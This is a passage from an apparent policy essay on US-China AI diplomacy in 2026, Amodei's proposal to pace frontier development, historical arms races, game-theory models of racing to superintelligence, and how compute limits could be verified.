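The receiving government would also have to believe the message. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese power station and Washington calls to say it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the call alone should not change Beijing's mind. Washington could send evidence, such as the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, but this might reveal how the model works or what it can do. Triolo thinks that the channel could stay useful in tense periods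 but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

Even an imperfect channel would probably be worth having. Neither side would have to give up any part of its AI programme, and a government that has already explained how it investigates accidents may be easier to believe when one happens.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, and that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

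Such comparisons could benefit both countries, since an unsafe model from either one might harm people in the other. They have limits, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid also shows the model's owner which skills the model lacks.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its controls on chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that the Chinese account of the talks included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own.

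The best-known result of the meeting comes from a CNBC interview the next day, in which Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The first of those phrases covers every military decision, including a drone's choice of target, while the second covers only major ones. Bessent did not say which decisions are major. He also did not say what a person has to do to be "involved", so approving a list of a thousand targets in a minute might count as involvement.

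Xinhua, China's state news agency, attributed a still broader statement to Xi: that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi made the statement to Trump, but he had said much the same in public in September, so it doesn't confirm a new military commitment. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

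The talks have not visibly changed American military plans. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed either.

The table separates what the governments put in writing at the three summits of 2026 from what people said about them.

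| | In writing | In interviews and remarks |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Wang Yi's official briefing leaves out AI | Bessent: a protocol against non-state actors. Guo: a dialogue between governments |
| **Washington, September** | Both governments: a dialogue and an incident channel | Trump: the United States will not slow down. Xi: AI must stay under human control |
| **Shenzhen, November** | China: greater cooperation on AI | Bessent: people involved in military decisions. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

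Trump and Xi may put some of the spoken promises in writing at their next meeting, likely at the G20 summit in Florida, which Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* dates to 14 and 15 December. Trade may take up much of their time, since the tariff truce expires on 10 January.

### What the two governments refused

The day after the September summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind. CBS News reports that he also ruled out sharing technology, saying that the leader in a race doesn't open its work to others.

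He sounded somewhat more flexible after Shenzhen, saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference around the same time, he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd.

Chinese officials did not propose slowing their own development either. They usually mention development and governance together, as Guo did in May. In his briefing, Wang Yi listed respect for each country's "right to development" among the conditions for a stable relationship. The phrase would cover AI, though he was not speaking specifically about it, and export controls are an obvious target of the phrase. Guo also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which the Trump administration is unlikely to accept.

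Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable" test of whether each side is sincere in talks about AI. Anyone can see whether a sale goes through, but to prove its good faith this way, Washington would have to give up the advantage it most wants to keep. Americans who want China to accept limits on its most advanced models while chip controls remain are asking for something just as difficult.

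Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's summary of his argument, the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change America's decision to compete. "We need not harbour excessive illusions in this regard," he told Bloomberg, in a report that The Straits Times carried.

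### Amodei's proposal to slow down

The most prominent proposal to limit capability came from a company. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay asks for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat.

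The proposal doesn't depend on Chinese consent, at least at first. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei writes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, and that if they slow down more, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible".

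Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers continue at the old American speed. China then gains six months on the United States every year. A lead of four months would last eight months, and a lead of 18 months would last three years. If the Americans worked at three quarters of their old speed, these periods would double. (The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese companies learn from American models, so the lead would probably last somewhat longer.)

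Estimates of the American lead differ. Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people thought it was two years. In January Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the best Chinese models were only months behind.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, a research institute, doubts that a larger lead would make the United States willing to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the country had to be before it could do so, and none had a clear answer. In her view, besides comparing models, they worry about Chinese advantages in other areas, many of which matter little to the most advanced AI, and treat ambitious Chinese plans as achievements. She thinks "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

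Her objection is serious because it holds even if China doesn't catch up. Measured progress has not eased American anxiety so far, and there is no reason to expect another six months of lead to ease it. She adds that one way to widen the gap is to develop American AI faster, including by having AI improve itself. A government that did this to slow down later would first speed up the development it was worried about.

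Amodei's aim of keeping the lead as large as possible makes the third thing he asks for, cooperation between countries, harder to get. It requires keeping advanced chips from China, and Chinese officials have complained about those export controls since Geneva. He could reply that China has shown the most interest in talking when it felt furthest behind, as it did after Mythos. Bessent says the same, though this explanation also makes American policy look good.

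### The same presidents and a different policy

The American and Chinese governments had no AI dialogue in 2025 but agreed to one in 2026. A change of president can't explain this, because Trump and Xi were both in office throughout those two years. The technology had changed, and Mythos and the July attack suggested that AI could harm both countries in ways neither intended. Any government would have to take that danger into account, and two rivals can be expected to cooperate where a new technology threatens them both, so the renewed talks fit the structural explanation fairly well.

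The danger doesn't explain the earlier years, however. Biden sought talks in 2023, long before a model like Mythos existed, and Trump let them lapse in 2025, when the risks were certainly no smaller. The two presidents faced the same rival but treated the dialogue differently, so leaders had a choice about whether to talk at all.

Trump also had some choice after Mythos, since he could have used it to justify more secrecy and a faster build-up, which would have suited the many policymakers who opposed formal talks. His advisers had also changed. David Sacks finished his term as the White House's AI adviser in March 2026, and Bessent became the main American voice on AI talks with China, according to Fudan University. Because Sacks left only weeks before Mythos appeared, it is hard to tell how much of the policy change came from the new model and how much from the new negotiator.

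Some writers hope that the shared danger will go further and lead the two powers to manage AI jointly. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, compares this hope to Reagan's remark to the United Nations in 1987 that humanity might unite against an alien threat. The columnist sees little evidence that China is interested, and there is little evidence that Trump is either. The dialogue, the incident channel and the promises about human control would all suit two governments that intended to keep competing as hard as before.

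This is weaker evidence that a limit on capability is impossible. Trump ruled out slowing down in principle, and neither government publicly proposed terms, so nobody knows what China would have offered in return for an American slowdown or whether a different president would have explored such a deal. Amodei's essay shows that people with influence were proposing something of the kind, but not that they could have persuaded a government to adopt it.

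The points Trump and Xi did agree on depend heavily on the two of them. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor could let his dialogue with China lapse, as Trump did with Biden's.

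## How far the earlier cases apply to AI

The battleship race, the Washington treaty and the four Soviet-American cases are well documented, but they are not a random sample of arms competitions. Four involve the same two governments, and in all six someone with influence proposed limits. Historians would have had less to debate about a race that nobody tried to stop. The cases can show how restraint succeeded or failed, but not how often it succeeds.

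### How arms races end

Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, drew up a wider list, of 13 races since 1840. He counted only peacetime races between two states or coalitions, and left out build-ups that had nothing to do with a rival, such as the growth of the American navy in the 1880s. The editor of a 1987 reprint added how each race ended.

| How the race ended | Number | Average length |
|---|---|---|
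| **War** | 5 | 5 years |
| **Arms limits** | 3 | 11 years |
| **Faded out** | 4 | 20 years |
| **Still going in 1987 (Soviet-American nuclear race)** | 1 | 41 years so far |

Huntington thought that the longer a race lasted, the less likely it was to end in war. The races that ended in war were shorter on average, but war itself cuts a race short, and four of the five ended in the Second World War. The pattern also depends heavily on when a race is counted as over. The list records the Anglo-German naval race as fading out in 1912, two years before the two countries went to war. The United States and Japan appear twice, first in a race that ended with the Washington treaty and then in one that ended at Pearl Harbor.

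Huntington also considered races in the quality of weapons less dangerous than races in their number. AI is mainly a race in quality, though the contest for chips and data centres is partly about quantity. But he thought the pressure to race was greatest between two roughly equal powers whose main grievances are against each other, which describes the United States and China fairly well.

People have drawn opposite lessons about whether arms races cause wars. Britain's foreign secretary said in 1914 that the arms race had made war inevitable, and the peacemakers of 1919 made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* points out that the 1930s seemed to prove them wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan.

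Political scientists have tried to settle the question by comparing how many military disputes between states became wars after an arms race with how many did so without one. In 1979 Michael Wallace found an enormous difference. Paul Diehl replied in 1983 that he could not reproduce Wallace's measure of an arms race, which might also have counted build-ups by only one side. Wallace had also split the two world wars into many separate pairs of enemies, so each war was counted many times. When Diehl counted again, most of the difference disappeared. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) then tested combinations of the competing measures and lists of disputes. Arming was associated with war in every combination, and leaving out the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The table includes one of her counts, which uses Diehl's measure.

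| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| **Wallace** | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| **Diehl** | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| **Sample** | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

A difference as large as Diehl's would turn up by chance about 3 times in 10, and one as large as Sample's about 3 times in 10,000.

All three counts include only states that were already in a dispute, so they miss any arms race that deterred a dispute from starting. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, made this criticism and looked for races during periods of rivalry instead. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on superintelligence, cite their article as evidence that arms races can cause conflict.

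None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect, because states arm when they already expect to fight. Spending figures also don't record motives, so it is hard to tell an arms race from two build-ups that happen to coincide. Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached something like a stalemate.

The safest lesson for AI is that arms races seem to go with a higher risk of war, though in Sample's count about three quarters of the disputes that followed one did not become wars. The studies offer little evidence on whether leaders could have limited the races. Measures based on military budgets would also miss most of the competition over AI, because companies pay for it.

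### What is different about AI

| | Civilian value | What a rival could see | Who built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | None | Hulls in shipyards for years | Shipyards working to government orders |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Electricity and medicine from the same materials | Tests, missile silos and, with access, plants | Governments and their contractors |
| **Biological weapons** | Vaccines and drugs from the same equipment | Almost nothing | Governments, partly under civilian cover |
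| **AI** | Uses in almost every industry | Data centres, but not what they compute | Companies selling to the public |

Governments that gave up battleships lost only the ships and saved a great deal of money, but a government that stopped developing AI would also give up new medicines, better software and economic growth. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. This is because outsiders can hardly tell military AI from civilian AI, so inspectors would have to look closely, and both the economy and the armed forces use AI so widely that a close look would expose commercial and military secrets. The Soviet Union had a similar fear about surveys of its uranium mines in 1946.

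Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering AI in general would probably fail. They propose limiting only projects to build superintelligence. Such projects would need the very largest data centres, and no economy yet depends on these projects. The distinction would work well if governments ran them separately from commercial AI. But at present, the companies that want to build superintelligence sell each new model as a product and use the income to pay for the next, so a limit on the largest projects would also restrict their main business.

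AI also spreads faster than earlier weapons. The Soviet Union took three years to match the first American two-stage hydrogen device. Its spies had given it some early help, but it still had to build reactors and separation plants. A finished AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief who copies them needs only chips to run it. Rivals can also train their own models on a better model's answers.

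When rivals can copy AI advances quickly, a lead is less valuable, which weakens one reason to race. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone too close together for any one of them to remake the international order. But easy copying also gives the leading country a reason to hide its work, which makes its intentions harder to judge.

Private ownership makes a limit on AI harder to agree on but, in one respect, easier to enforce. In 1922 governments could end the battleship race by cancelling their own orders. AI products such as ChatGPT are sold to the public, so the US government would have to make American companies give up sales, and they would lobby against this. But only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, and they depend on governments for contracts and permits.

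Vaynman and Volpe want to use that dependence to form an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would put special hardware, watermarks or safety procedures into military AI so that others could recognise it. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing markets. This might make the military competition easier to monitor, but it would not limit how capable AI became, and a government planning a surprise would have good reason to leave these features out.

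Whether AI favours attack or defence is still mostly guesswork. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, expects it to favour defence on land once both sides have it. Better sensors and targeting make troops easier to hit, and attackers are more exposed because they have to cross open ground, as drone warfare in Ukraine has already shown. He also thinks AI-assisted hacking could make generals more cautious, because neither side could be sure its own systems would work. But if only one side could find and block every intrusion while disabling the other's communications, it might gain a large advantage, at least for a time.

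Because of these differences, the earlier cases apply to AI only in part. Biological weapons resemble AI most closely in how hard they are to inspect, but both governments could do without them. AI resembles nuclear weapons mainly in the power people expect it to bring.

### Would the winner dominate?

The case for racing without much caution depends heavily on whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon thinks such an advantage is unlikely over a country with nuclear weapons.

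Until 1945, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do the most damage it could to the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step. North Korea has 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but no American president can safely invade it. According to Fearon, a country with far better AI, a much larger economy and swarms of drones would face the same problem against a nuclear-armed rival. To escape it, the country would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets.

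A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores, and hit them at the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Suppose the target has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 300 is then about 5 per cent, and on average three survive. Even at 99.9 per cent, at least one weapon survives about a quarter of the time. (The figures are only illustrative.)

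That calculation treats each weapon separately, but an AI system that broke into the rival's command network might disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that governments can isolate these networks more thoroughly than they do now, and that the damage would probably be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the rival repaired its communications.

Defence looks no easier. The other side could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the country as traffickers smuggle cocaine.

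Fearon's argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. AI might help a country seize territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to defend, and he mentions a Chinese attack on American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. Governments might also respond to small improvements in first-strike weapons by building more weapons of their own or keeping them in a more dangerous state of readiness. He also sets aside AI that could control people's minds, which he finds fanciful. If he is right about the rest, Washington and Beijing still have reasons to compete over AI, but neither needs to skip safety precautions for fear that a rival a few months ahead could conquer it.

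But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government might attack merely because it feared that its rival was about to gain such an advantage. It could use missiles, or it could use sabotage, assassination or hacking, which might be hard to trace. He compares this with Japan in 1941, whose leaders began a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse.

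Katzke and Futerman turn this danger into an argument against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner mastery over other states, they argue, a country that openly raced to build it would threaten its rivals' survival and give them reason to attack its data centres first. Rivals would hold back only if they did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or expected to win themselves. But their ignorance of the stakes would contradict the reason for racing, a project that needs enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret, and if rivals expect to win, the racing country's victory is far from certain. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint and more resilient societies instead of threats of preventive war.

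The belief that AI will bring a decisive advantage would work like a structural pressure if nearly every informed adviser shared it. But Biden's officials and several of Trump's advisers disagreed about it, and specialists on nuclear strategy dispute what AGI could do. A president who races because he expects total victory has therefore chosen between competing opinions. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival is nervous. He concedes that the government has little influence over this compared with companies, which attract investors by promoting AI's potential.

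### How a shared danger changes the game

Winning a battleship race did not endanger the winner, but the country that builds the most powerful AI system might lose control of it, and the resulting disaster could reach both that country and its rival. This possibility can turn a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is always the better choice, into a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other.

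*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models two countries that each develop AGI either carefully or fast. The first to succeed gets a payoff of *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes fast, the careful one's probability of being first is *x*, which is below one half. If either goes fast, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

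A country that speeds up while its rival stays careful raises its chance of winning from ½ to 1 − *x*. On average this gains it

*(½ − x)(A − B)*

If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, both can stay careful, though they may still race out of mistrust. For instance, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.1, the gain is 0.4 × 80 = 32, so the shared cost *c* would have to exceed 32 for careful development to be stable.

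In a second version, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the countries earn ordinary profits from AI in the meantime. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. Let *C* be each country's profit per round when both are careful, and *F* the profit from going fast against a careful rival. If each country picks one speed and keeps to it, both can stay careful when

*((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F*

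With the same numbers and a shared cost of 20, the square bracket equals 12. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving each round, careful development must earn about 1.3 more per round than going fast. If the chance is one in two, it must earn 12 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as people expect AGI sooner. In practice, companies seem to earn more by releasing models quickly, which makes *C − F* negative and the condition even harder to meet.

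Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that one of the countries will build AGI, so cooperation means developing it carefully, not halting development. They also assume that both governments see the same risk, and that the danger is no greater when two countries rush than when one does.

An invented example without those last two assumptions shows how much the result depends on the numbers. Two governments can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning is worth +10, losing is worth −10, and if both hold back, each gets 0. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning, so that outcome is worth 0 on average.

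Suppose first that the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if one country races and 8 per cent if both do.

- A country that races alone expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- A country that holds back while the other races expects 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5.
- If both race, each expects 0.92 × 0 − 0.08 × 100 = −8.

| Risk of 5% or 8% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −14.5, 4.5 |
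| **A races** | 4.5, −14.5 | −8, −8 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4.5 by racing instead of 0, and if B races, A gets −8 by racing instead of −14.5. The same goes for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get −8, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither raced.

If the chance of catastrophe rises to 10 per cent when one side races and 15 per cent when both do, the expected value of racing alone is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The expected value of holding back alone is 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19, and if both race, each side expects −15.

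| Risk of 10% or 15% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −19 | −15, −15 |

A now does better to hold back if B does, but still does better to race if B races, which makes this a stag hunt. The game changes when the risk of catastrophe from racing alone reaches one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe.

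An online post from 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches much the same result. It finds that the change comes at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. It also notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk from AI at 10 per cent or more. Their figures do not measure quite the same risk as the example, and neither man decides for a government, but they show that the higher estimates are not fringe views.

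In a stag hunt, restraint is possible but not easy. In the second table, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will. Katzke and Futerman are much more hopeful and say that checks on the other side could be "far from perfect" and still be enough. In their payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race 1, while a country racing alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0, so each side needs to be only about 11 per cent sure of the other. (This assumes their table lists the column player's payoff first, because in the usual order restraint would be the best choice even against a rival that races.) The two thresholds differ only because the tables assign different values to the outcomes, and nobody can measure how bad each outcome would be.

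The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose A believes the lower estimates and B the higher ones. A will race whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it sees that A won't, so it races as well. Both think this result is worse than mutual restraint. Evidence that convinces only B changes nothing, and A may suspect that B is exaggerating the danger to slow A down, as Chinese officials suspected the Americans of doing in Geneva.

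Both governments could privately accept the higher estimates and still race. If B thinks there is an even chance that A still believes the lower ones, B can't be 80 per cent sure that A will hold back. Joint testing of dangerous models could help, since each government would see the same evidence and know that the other had seen it. Penalties could help too. If a lone racer lost 5 points for breaking an agreement, racing alone would be worth −0.5 to A even on the lower estimates, and A would have reason to keep the agreement as long as B did.

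An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they share the risk while the winner keeps the prize. It describes holding back as certain defeat, but a state that holds back loses only if the other side races, which an agreement would try to prevent. The argument is stronger for a leader who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction. If catastrophe counts as −10 in the example, the same as losing, racing while the other side holds back remains attractive until the risk reaches 50 per cent.

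In other models, governments have more ways to harm each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China sabotage each other's work in a single round. Repeated play, the prospect of new weapons and the option of a first strike all worsen the outcome. In the model, only a growing risk of disaster for both countries makes cooperation possible.

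All these models treat each country as a single player. But the American side of the race consists of several companies that also race each other, so a president who wanted restraint would first have to get it from those companies.

### What outsiders could check

Even in a stag hunt, each government needs a reason to believe the other is holding back. The table lists what governments could check as of 2026 if they agreed to try.

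| | What they could check | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Production and sales, because very few companies make them | Smuggling and resale |
| **Large data centres** | Construction, from satellites | What the computers inside are doing |
| **Large training runs** | Records of how companies used their chips, with access to the sites | Runs on undeclared chips or divided among many sites |
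| **Finished models and new methods** | Very little | Copies, theft and research by small teams |

Chips are the most promising place to start, but governments don't yet count them well. The highest estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the lowest, even though the United States is already trying to stop the smuggling.

Data centres are as hard to hide as the radars that the ABM Treaty restricted. But while a radar's size and position showed what it was for, a data centre looks the same whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that outside observation alone is unlikely to show which it is doing. He suggests accounting for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so if inspectors know how many chips a company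 has, they can work out the most it could have computed. The company then shows what it used the chips for, and inspectors try to keep the unexplained remainder small.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and can account for 8.5 million of those chip-days. The missing 500,000 chip-days would be enough to run about 5,600 chips for the whole period. Whether that matters depends on how much anyone could do with 5,600 chips.

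A limit on computing would become harder to enforce each year, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computing to reach the same ability. If the requirement halved each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in three years. An agreement would have to keep lowering its limit, which would eventually restrict ordinary businesses and universities. Katzke and Futerman admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

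A limit on computing might even speed up the development of AI methods that use fewer chips. When the Washington treaty capped battleships, the navies put their effort into cruisers. A cap on chips would likewise give researchers a stronger reason to find more efficient methods, as DeepSeek did under the American export controls. Such an agreement might gain several years but would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

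Brundage thinks inspectors could cover the most advanced systems but not the many smaller ones. The checks he has in mind go well beyond satellites, and governments took years to develop such checks for nuclear treaties. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, which may provide some practice, but that promise doesn't give China a way to check American companies.

He also proposes giving countries access to new chips only if they comply, with the option of switching the chips off remotely if they cheat. This would offer China something it badly wants. But Washington would have to give up some of the export controls that protect its lead, and Beijing would have to rely on chips that a rival could turn off.

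### One project for everyone

Some people propose avoiding much of this by having a single international body build the most advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman mention one such proposal, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis put forward in 2023. Its members would forbid anyone but the consortium to develop the most advanced systems.

The consortium would closely resemble the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. It would simplify inspection in the same way, because any large project outside it would be illegal. Governments would also quarrel, as they did then, over who gives up what first. The United States would have to share its best methods with China before it could be sure that China had no project of its own, and China would have to stop work while American companies were still ahead.

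The 1946 plan assumed that other countries would notice at once if a government seized the Authority's plants. That assumption would transfer badly to AI, because a member of an AI consortium could cheat by secretly copying a finished model, and the other members might not find out until it used the copy.
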